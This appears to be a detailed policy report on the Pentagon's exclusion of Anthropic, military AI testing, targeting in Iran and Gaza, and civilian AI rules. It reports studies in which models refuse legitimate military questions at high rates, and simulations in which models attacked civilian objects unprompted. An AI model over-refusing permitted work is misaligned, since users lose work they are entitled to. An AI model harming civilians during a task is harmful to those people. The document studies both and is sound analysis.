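Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court reasoned that training Claude not to perform certain tasks shapes the model's design and operation, which counts as "manipulating" them. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

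The majority also accepted that only exclusion would suffice, and that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude. The judges thought he could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because the need was urgent. The Pentagon later considered those objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

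Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Courts often read lists this way. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

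The statute's text gives the majority some support, because Congress included "extract data" in the list without requiring malice. But the consequences Henderson feared are real. The National Law Review points out that a software company could also count as a risk if it can send out an update or cut off a customer for not paying its bill. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security, but that requirement will restrain him little if judges defer to him as readily as they did here.

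### Speech or a refusal to sign?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei both criticised and rejected the Pentagon's demand, and the orders came the next day.

Lin thought the criticism was the cause. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security problem, and the department had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news, and then Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology.

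Katsas thought Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon to act. In a passage that Reason reprinted, he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic had finally rejected the clause. Henderson did not address this question because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone.

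The timing fits both explanations, and Michael's memorandum cites both the contract terms and the press. The Pentagon's treatment of a supplier that refused without publicity would be the best evidence, but the record contains no such case. Lin's explanation is most convincing for the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which could not have protected any military system. It is less convincing for the narrower exclusion, since a buyer might well drop a supplier that rejected an essential term, whatever the supplier said in public.

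### Contract clauses and trained refusals

The courts described the same product quite differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic has little control over Claude once the Pentagon is using it. The company cannot see the prompts, enforce its two contractual limits, change the model, or switch it off. The model does not update itself, so Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence.

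The D.C. Circuit focused on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks that government users requested.

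The record supports that concern less than the majority's wording suggests. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved only the commercial version, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the majority cited.

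Both descriptions can be true, because a usage policy is separate from a model's training. But this creates a problem for the government, which demanded a change to the contract, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion largely because of the training. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, the same model would have refused the same requests the next day. The government told the California court that it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of" its contractual rights, so Lin concluded that signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

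If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, its ban on mass surveillance protects Americans only as long as the Pentagon keeps its word. The clause would give Anthropic grounds to complain if it learned of a violation, but would not prevent one.

The Pentagon tests each model with prompts that imitate real tasks. These tests should catch a model that always refuses to help plan a drone strike, but they might miss a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the hearing and that Katsas worried about its unpredictability.

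These are reasonable worries about every frontier model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it didn't trust the company. OpenAI says it hosts its model for the Pentagon and controls the software that blocks prohibited uses, which gives it more opportunity to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had. A future secretary could designate OpenAI as well under the majority's reading of "manipulate".

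### The case for each side

The government's case starts with a commander's need to rely on the software. Suppose a swarm of fast boats is attacking a warship, and the crew wants an AI model to choose targets and open fire because people would be too slow. The laws of war may allow this. If the supplier's contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare, the crew must decide whether the clause applies, ask for an exception, or do without the tool. Any of these could lead to deaths. The uncertainty also affects planning months earlier, since planners won't want to build a defence around software that may be unavailable when needed.

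The government can also argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should choose which lawful operations the country carries out. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

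Michael reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin gave it less weight. Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection. The Pentagon could reasonably want to avoid such conversations, but this one did not interrupt any operation.

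Anthropic argues that a use can be lawful even if the model can't do it reliably. If Claude mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires, nobody can correct the error. The company that trained and tested the model is well placed to know how it fails, and selling it for a task the company expects it to get wrong would be irresponsible. The law does not ban every unreliable weapon in advance, so a standard of "any lawful use" can still allow such tasks.

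Anthropic thinks surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. For example, an analyst who asked Claude to trace one suspect's contacts might receive detailed profiles of hundreds of innocent people, assembled from data the government had obtained legally.

The judges did not have to decide whether the two limits were wise. If the Pentagon needed a tool without them and Anthropic would not supply one, the two could have stopped working together, as Amodei had offered. The government wanted to go further because other contractors also sold it products that contained Claude, and it argued that ordinary procurement rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that the rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem. The subcontractor problem was still the government's best reason for designating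 Anthropic instead of only cancelling its contract.

### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most that its Pentagon agreement was worth in a year, and about 14% of the $14 billion annual run rate it stated in February:

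$2,000 million ÷ $14,000 million ≈ 14%

These are the company's own forecasts, although the government did not rebut them. The actual losses Anthropic could cite before Lin suspended the bans on 26 March were much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and many defence contractors considered dropping Claude.

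The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The judges accepted that some of the harm would be irreparable because Anthropic could not recover damages from the government if it won, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. In September the majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion.

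Judge Lin thought Anthropic's growth after March proved little, since her injunction was blocking the bans. But the injunction did not block the second designation, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could evidently survive exclusion from Pentagon work. Nobody knows how it would have fared if every military contractor had been forced to choose between Claude and the Pentagon.

That distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Contractors cannot use Claude "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract that contains the ban, but it is unclear whether this covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and keeps the books for both military and civilian work. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, which would give the Pentagon part of the wider boycott that Lin blocked.

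### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also challenges the rulings on notice and free speech. It warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

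On 18 November the government opposed the request for a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but a split panel and a new question of statutory meaning also make a rehearing more likely than usual. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

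In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would need a new appeal to challenge the August ruling. It is unclear whether it has filed one.

### What a supplier can now expect

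A developer that refuses an "any lawful use" clause now risks losing its own contract and, unless the D.C. Circuit changes course, having the Pentagon remove its model from other contractors' military work. The Pentagon need not accuse the developer of bad faith to do this. This puts considerably more pressure on suppliers to accept the clause. Under the California ruling, however, officials may not cut a supplier off from unrelated private business for refusing the clause, or punish it for arguing its case in public.

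The Pentagon still wants Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic first released for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos at about the same time. The government did not explain to Lin why it would seek such work from a company it considered an unacceptable risk.

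Neither court decided whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model on its terms. Lin cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act only as evidence that the Pentagon did not regard Anthropic as dangerous. The D.C. Circuit ruled on a buyer's power to refuse a product, which is different from the power to demand one.

The February orders contained a small element of compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the courts did not have to decide whether it could have refused.

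An order under the Defense Production Act would now be awkward, because the government would have to call Claude essential to national defence while maintaining a formal finding that its use endangers national security. But Hegseth could withdraw the finding, and he might have good reason to if Anthropic developed a model that no competitor could match. Excluding the company would then hurt the Pentagon too, so compulsion would be a more useful threat than exclusion.

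## What tests and use in war show about fielded AI

The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because Claude's training might make it refuse lawful military work. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often general models refuse military requests. The results range from almost never to almost always, mainly because the researchers asked very different questions.

### How often models refuse

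FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the highest refusal rates, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe.

The 31 public models in the study refused between 25.8% of the questions (the Chinese model DeepSeek R1) and 98.2% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%, xAI's Grok 4 45% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 34%. Claude returned a blank answer to another 13%, probably because of a separate filter. Refusal rates also depended on settings. One version of Grok refused 42% of the questions normally and 83% when it reasoned before answering.

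These figures do not show how often models would refuse a soldier's questions, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If one in 20 of a soldier's questions were of this kind, a model that refused half of them and no others would refuse only 2.5% of the soldier's questions. The company also keeps the veterans' questions private, so outsiders cannot judge whether all of them are legitimate. It also sells a product that benefits from the finding.

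At the other extreme, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Most of the models refused nothing, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. The rates were low partly because the researchers had removed violent wording from the questions so that it would not trigger safety filters. The few questions that models refused included some about when troops may fire, where a soldier would most want an answer. The researchers, at Virginia Tech, had funding from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

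*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems, asking nine models to plan operations in 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. All three refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict but none from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. This suggests the models were reacting to the political sensitivity of the subject more than the legality of the request.

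The study has two weaknesses. Three of the nine models also judged the answers, including their own. The study also dates all its testing to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 Pro until March, so its account of the testing is at least partly wrong.

A model should refuse illegal military requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested eight models in 2025 on 322 requests for help that would break the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests.

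| Study | What the models received | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 questions that veterans considered legitimate but likely to be refused | 25.8% to 98.2% |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions on military rules, without violent wording | 0% to 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 136 battlefield scenarios | 0.7% to 18.4% |
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 unlawful requests | Above 90% for most models |

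A model that refuses openly illegal requests may still recommend an illegal act in the middle of a plan. GPT-4o refused more than 98% of the requests in Mavi's test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested it and two other models in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Nobody had asked them to break the law, so screening for illegal requests would not have prevented these attacks.

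The results of Li and colleagues also support this. Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often than GPT-5.4 Pro but complied with the law of war more often, in 92% of cases compared with 88.5%. Three small models that can run on a laptop hardly ever refused and complied in only 31% to 38.5% of cases. When the researchers compressed these models to save memory, compliance fell as low as 7.5%. This low compliance matters more for drones and soldiers' tablets, which may have to use small, compressed models, than for servers running large ones.

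### What a model loses when it refuses less

The EdgeRunner study also measured the effect of altering one of the company's own models to refuse less. Before that change, the model answered only 3% of the veterans' questions. The company had adapted it for military work from an open OpenAI model, but training on military material alone had hardly changed its refusals.

The researchers then made a series of altered versions. They compared each version's scores on military tasks, such as combat medicine and aircraft maintenance, with the original's. They also used a public truthfulness test, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

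| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Harmful non-military prompts refused | Change in military task scores | Change in truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unaltered | 3% | 95% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Moderately altered | 70% | 57% | −2% | −13% |
| Heavily altered | 93% | 10% | −14% | −17% |
| Most altered | 83% | 4% | −34% | −22% |

The moderate version answered far more questions and lost little skill on average, which seems a good trade-off for a soldier, but it was clearly less truthful and complied with many more harmful requests unrelated to the military. The heavy version lost 28% on personnel questions and 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers read its mistakes and found no pattern that would warn a user which answers to distrust.

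The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" could therefore conflict with its demand for truthful models. The conflict is not inevitable, because this was one technique on one small model, and a developer that trains a frontier model from the start has better options. Another EdgeRunner model, built on a different base, answered 64% of the questions without the alteration. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep safety behaviour that does not interfere with a mission, but they did not test whether the altered versions would still refuse an unlawful military order.

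### The models that replaced Claude

None of these studies tested the versions the US military now uses. By June 2026 the Pentagon was trying out models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Work on Maven, the targeting and command software, moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

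Michael, who had led the fight with Anthropic, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Those preferences don't measure accuracy, since a fast, popular model may still misidentify a building. His better argument was that depending on one supplier, whichever it was, had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often.

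The models on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, have milder uses. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, in *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*, says Grok for Government is meant for supply chains and strategic research, but also reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Grok with speeding up the analysis of munitions and targets in operations. Civilian agencies can also get Grok for Government through the General Services Administration. If they receive the same configuration as the military, any loosening of its refusals would apply to them too.

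It is harder to find out who tests these models. Suppliers test them, and the Pentagon checks a model's security before allowing it on a network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy lieutenant in a personal capacity, found that network approval routinely takes three to six months, although Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. A 2024 Pentagon manual requires the government to test AI with data the contractor did not use in training. But each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's results.

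In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for testing AI models, including their performance, security and ethical use. Common standards could make approval more reliable, and also quicker, because the Navy would not have to repeat a sound Air Force test.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The 2024 manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures such as rifles jamming in Vietnam. It reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a programme manager who wants to hurry a weapon into service cannot overrule it.

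On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and because the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

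Sources disagree about the office's size before the cuts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts authorised posts, which may be vacant. Its table adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June (a cut of two-thirds) and 45 in January 2026, about half the original number. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which also cites GAO, gives 126 civilian posts before the cuts.

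The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, although GAO says several factors contributed. According to the GAO findings quoted in the letter, staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lacked access to test data for about two months because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that managed it. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

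Former officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding, but feared losing an independent check. The lawmakers behind the letter added that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026, and had since removed the office's annual reports from its website. The lawmakers are political opponents of Hegseth, but GAO is not, and its findings support much of their case. Neither the lawmakers nor GAO names a weapon that failed because of the cuts, but that is to be expected so soon, and such a failure would be harder to discover with fewer testers and no public reports.

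Most chatbots were never on the office's list, so the cuts did not remove a check on them. The cuts matter more for AI inside weapons, particularly in programmes that buy equipment through a faster route. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026.

### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 US forces struck targets around Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials confirmed the raid but not any AI model's role in it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed people, that the military had used Claude through Palantir, the contractor behind Maven. Axios reported that Claude was used during the raid, not only in planning it, but could not establish what Claude did.

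The court record partly supports the reports, because the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The complaint makes it likely that the military had used Claude in a real operation, but does not show what for. "Use" could mean summarising intercepted messages or choosing a target. Venezuelan officials reported dozens of deaths, and no public evidence connects any of them to an AI model's output.

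More is known about the use of AI in the war with Iran. The United States and Israel began a large air campaign there on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using several advanced AI tools, which he did not name, to sort through large amounts of data. He said people made the final decisions on what to strike.

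The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, again citing unnamed sources, named Claude as one of the AI systems used. According to the Post, Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. US forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If these press accounts are right, AI helped select targets as well as do background research, but the accounts do not show how closely anyone checked each suggestion.

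On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible and had traced the mistake to outdated intelligence. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of the base.

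The outdated intelligence does not show whether AI contributed to the error. An analyst may have put the building on a target list years earlier, in which case the error would have happened without AI. Or software may have drawn on the old record and moved the building up the list. AI could also have contributed indirectly, by speeding up targeting so much that nobody had time to compare the record with recent satellite pictures. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know who or what first proposed the target, which record it came from, and how long the reviewer spent on it. The public accounts of the strike leave out these details, so although the strike shows a fatal failure in targeting, it is not yet evidence that AI failed.

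The military kept using Claude for months after Trump ordered it to stop. *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*, an AFP report published by TAG24 on 1 May, says that Claude was still in use on classified systems. In September, the last 10% of the classified work had yet to move. The continued use did not defy the order, which allowed six months for the change and which a judge suspended in March. But it shows how hard it is to remove a model that other software depends on.

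Whether people made the final decisions in Iran also matters to the dispute over Anthropic's usage policy. If they did, Claude's reported work there fell outside the company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon fought a major air campaign with a model whose supplier had refused to drop its two limits. That would weaken the claim that the limits made Claude unusable in war, but it would not address the Pentagon's concern about future battles that move too fast for people to approve each shot.

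### Ukraine's faster approvals

The Pentagon has not published a list of the tests it has waived for AI. Ukraine's wartime rules for buying and approving weapons are mostly public, so the checks Ukraine shortened are easier to identify.

In peacetime, a new Ukrainian weapon had to pass full state trials before the armed forces formally adopted it, which could take years. Under martial law, the defence ministry can instead admit a drone for use after shorter trials and give it a supply code so that state agencies can buy it. Officials say this takes weeks. Military units can also buy drones themselves, and a government marketplace lets them choose models with points they earn for confirmed hits. A manufacturer whose drones keep failing should therefore lose customers, so experience at the front partly replaces the missing trials.

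Software received similar treatment. Volunteers and soldiers used Delta, a digital map of the battlefield, before the government formally approved it in February 2023. To protect Delta's servers from Russian missiles, the government also let the military keep them abroad, which peacetime rules on state data would have made difficult. The haste carried some risk. In December 2022, Ukraine's cyber emergency team warned that hackers were sending Delta's users fake security updates that stole files. A longer approval process might not have stopped this, though, because phishing of this kind exploits users' trust.

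Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, up from a few thousand a year. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones caused 60% to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment, but that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming, weather and inexperienced pilots cause many of these failures, so this failure rate does not measure the problems that the shorter trials missed.

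A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can fail most of the time and still be worth buying. Ukraine's experience is therefore a good argument for quickly approving cheap equipment whose failures are obvious and mostly harmless to bystanders. It is a much weaker argument for quickly approving software that recommends targets, because a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one until the strike.

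AI is also starting to guide some Ukrainian drones over the last stretch to the target, after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this can raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that is accurate, AI can make a weapon more reliable, and perhaps safer for people near the target. But the hit rate measures only how often drones reach the object that the pilot or software selected, whether or not that object was a lawful target.

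### Human review under time pressure

The US military says people decide what to strike. The protection this gives depends on how long they have and what they can see. The most detailed allegations on this point are about Israel's war in Gaza.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said an earlier check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time.

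At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 names an hour. If one name in ten was wrong, 18 of them would be mistakes, and checking each person's sex would catch few of those. A person would formally make every decision, but the strikes would have almost the same error rate as the software.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers under pressure may not carry out an examination that the rules require. Neither the testimony of six anonymous officers nor the military's description of its rules establishes how often officers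 relied on a 20-second review instead of the required examination.

The American accounts have the same gap. OpenAI's contract and Directive 3000.09 both rely on human control or judgment, but neither sets a minimum time for a review or requires the reviewer to look at evidence the AI did not supply. The military could insert known errors into a targeting exercise and count how many the reviewers catch at different speeds, which would cost little.

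## Whether civilian AI rules have loosened as military demand has grown

Since 2024, governments have tightened civilian AI rules more often than they have loosened them, even though armed forces have bought far more AI over the same period. If military demand had spilled over into civilian life, the rules should have become looser. When governments did loosen a rule, they usually said they wanted to help companies compete, although American officials often treat competition with China as a matter of national security too. The clearest recent case of governments relaxing civilian protections to help defence involves European arms factories.

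### Public rules on AI since 2024

| Date | Military demand around that time | Change in civilian AI rules | Direction | Main reason its makers gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI has lifted its general ban on military use | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Tighter | Protecting health, safety and rights in a single market |
| January 2025 | A 2024 memorandum has told US security agencies to adopt AI faster | President Trump revokes the Biden order on AI safety | Looser | Innovation, competitiveness and national security |
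| August 2025 | The Pentagon has just made awards to four developers | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin | Tighter | Timetable set in 2024 |
| August 2025 | The same awards | Illinois bars AI from providing therapy | Tighter | Protecting patients |
| September 2025 | Talks with Anthropic over GenAI.mil are about to begin | California enacts SB 53 | Tighter | Public safety and trust, alongside innovation |
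| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Tighter | Public safety, in the absence of federal rules |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Looser, if they succeed | Avoiding 50 sets of rules and staying ahead of rivals |
| June 2026 | Trump tells security agencies to move faster on AI | Executive Order 14409 sets up testing before release | Tighter, but voluntary | Cyber security |
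| July 2026 | Hegseth's deadline for "any lawful use" clauses passes | The EU delays its high-risk duties | Looser | Late technical standards and costs to business |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | The European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | Tighter | Timetable set in 2024 |
| September 2026 | Most classified work has moved from Claude to other models | Six companies sign a White House accord | Tighter, but voluntary | Controlling very capable models |

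Eight of the eleven changes tightened the rules and three loosened them. The count is crude, because two of the eight are voluntary, while Trump's revocation of the Biden order ended a nationwide reporting duty for developers. The EU's steps also followed a timetable set before most of the Pentagon's purchases. The American states are a better test because they passed new laws while the Pentagon was buying AI.

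Two of those states ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures first passed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than their use. He signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Technology companies had lobbied hard against both bills, and neither governor gave defence as a reason for softening them.

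The Illinois laws have even less to do with the military. The state limits the use of AI in therapy and, since January 2026, has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

Selling to the Pentagon has not protected OpenAI from state officials either. Broadband Breakfast reports that California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over its testing practices, and that OpenAI called the suit unfair. A month earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that it supported mandatory shutdown controls and annual independent audits.

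International declarations have shifted away from their early focus on safety. Governments concentrated on safety at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. MeriTalk contrasts this with the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and fits the Trump administration's preferences. Neither declaration is binding, so the change shows what governments now want to be seen supporting more than what companies must do.

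### Competition with China and the June order

Defence and competitiveness are hard to separate in American policy because officials invoke them together. When Trump revoked the Biden order, he cited economic competitiveness and national security in the same sentence. In his December order against state AI laws, he similarly argued that American leadership in AI would make the country richer and safer. But "national security" here mostly means staying ahead of China. The Pentagon could put a chatbot on its own network without any weakening of consumer protection in states such as Illinois.

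Executive Order 14409 shows how security arguments can either tighten or loosen a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials began to consider testing such models before release. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an early draft of the order would have made this testing compulsory. A draft also gave the government 90 days for its review.

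Trump was due to sign the order in late May but cancelled at the last minute. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, he said he disliked parts of it and worried that it would hold the United States back against China. Technology companies and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had also objected. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and made it voluntary. Fear of losing a race had weakened a rule that was prompted by fear of cyber attacks, much as the economic models of AI races would predict.

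The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, gives the main decision to the director of the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA). The process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
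3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

Nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order is based on national security, not consumer protection, so it adds no safeguards for privacy or civil rights. The order would not cover a model that gave dangerous medical advice but was poor at hacking.

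The NSA has useful expertise for this job, since few civilian agencies know as much about breaking into computers. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it reportedly uses Mythos itself, and a model that can break into an American bank can also break into a foreign ministry. Some of the agency's staff could therefore see an opportunity in a test result that others see as a warning.

Outsiders could hardly tell which consideration won. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing early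 users against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's experience makes this fear reasonable, though a company can decline to take part in the process.

The order may slightly change civilian access to new models. A hospital or bank that wants a powerful new model to check its own software might have to wait up to a month longer, or might get early access if officials put it on the list. This is close to spillover because a security agency would be influencing civilian access, but the order adds a check rather than removing one.

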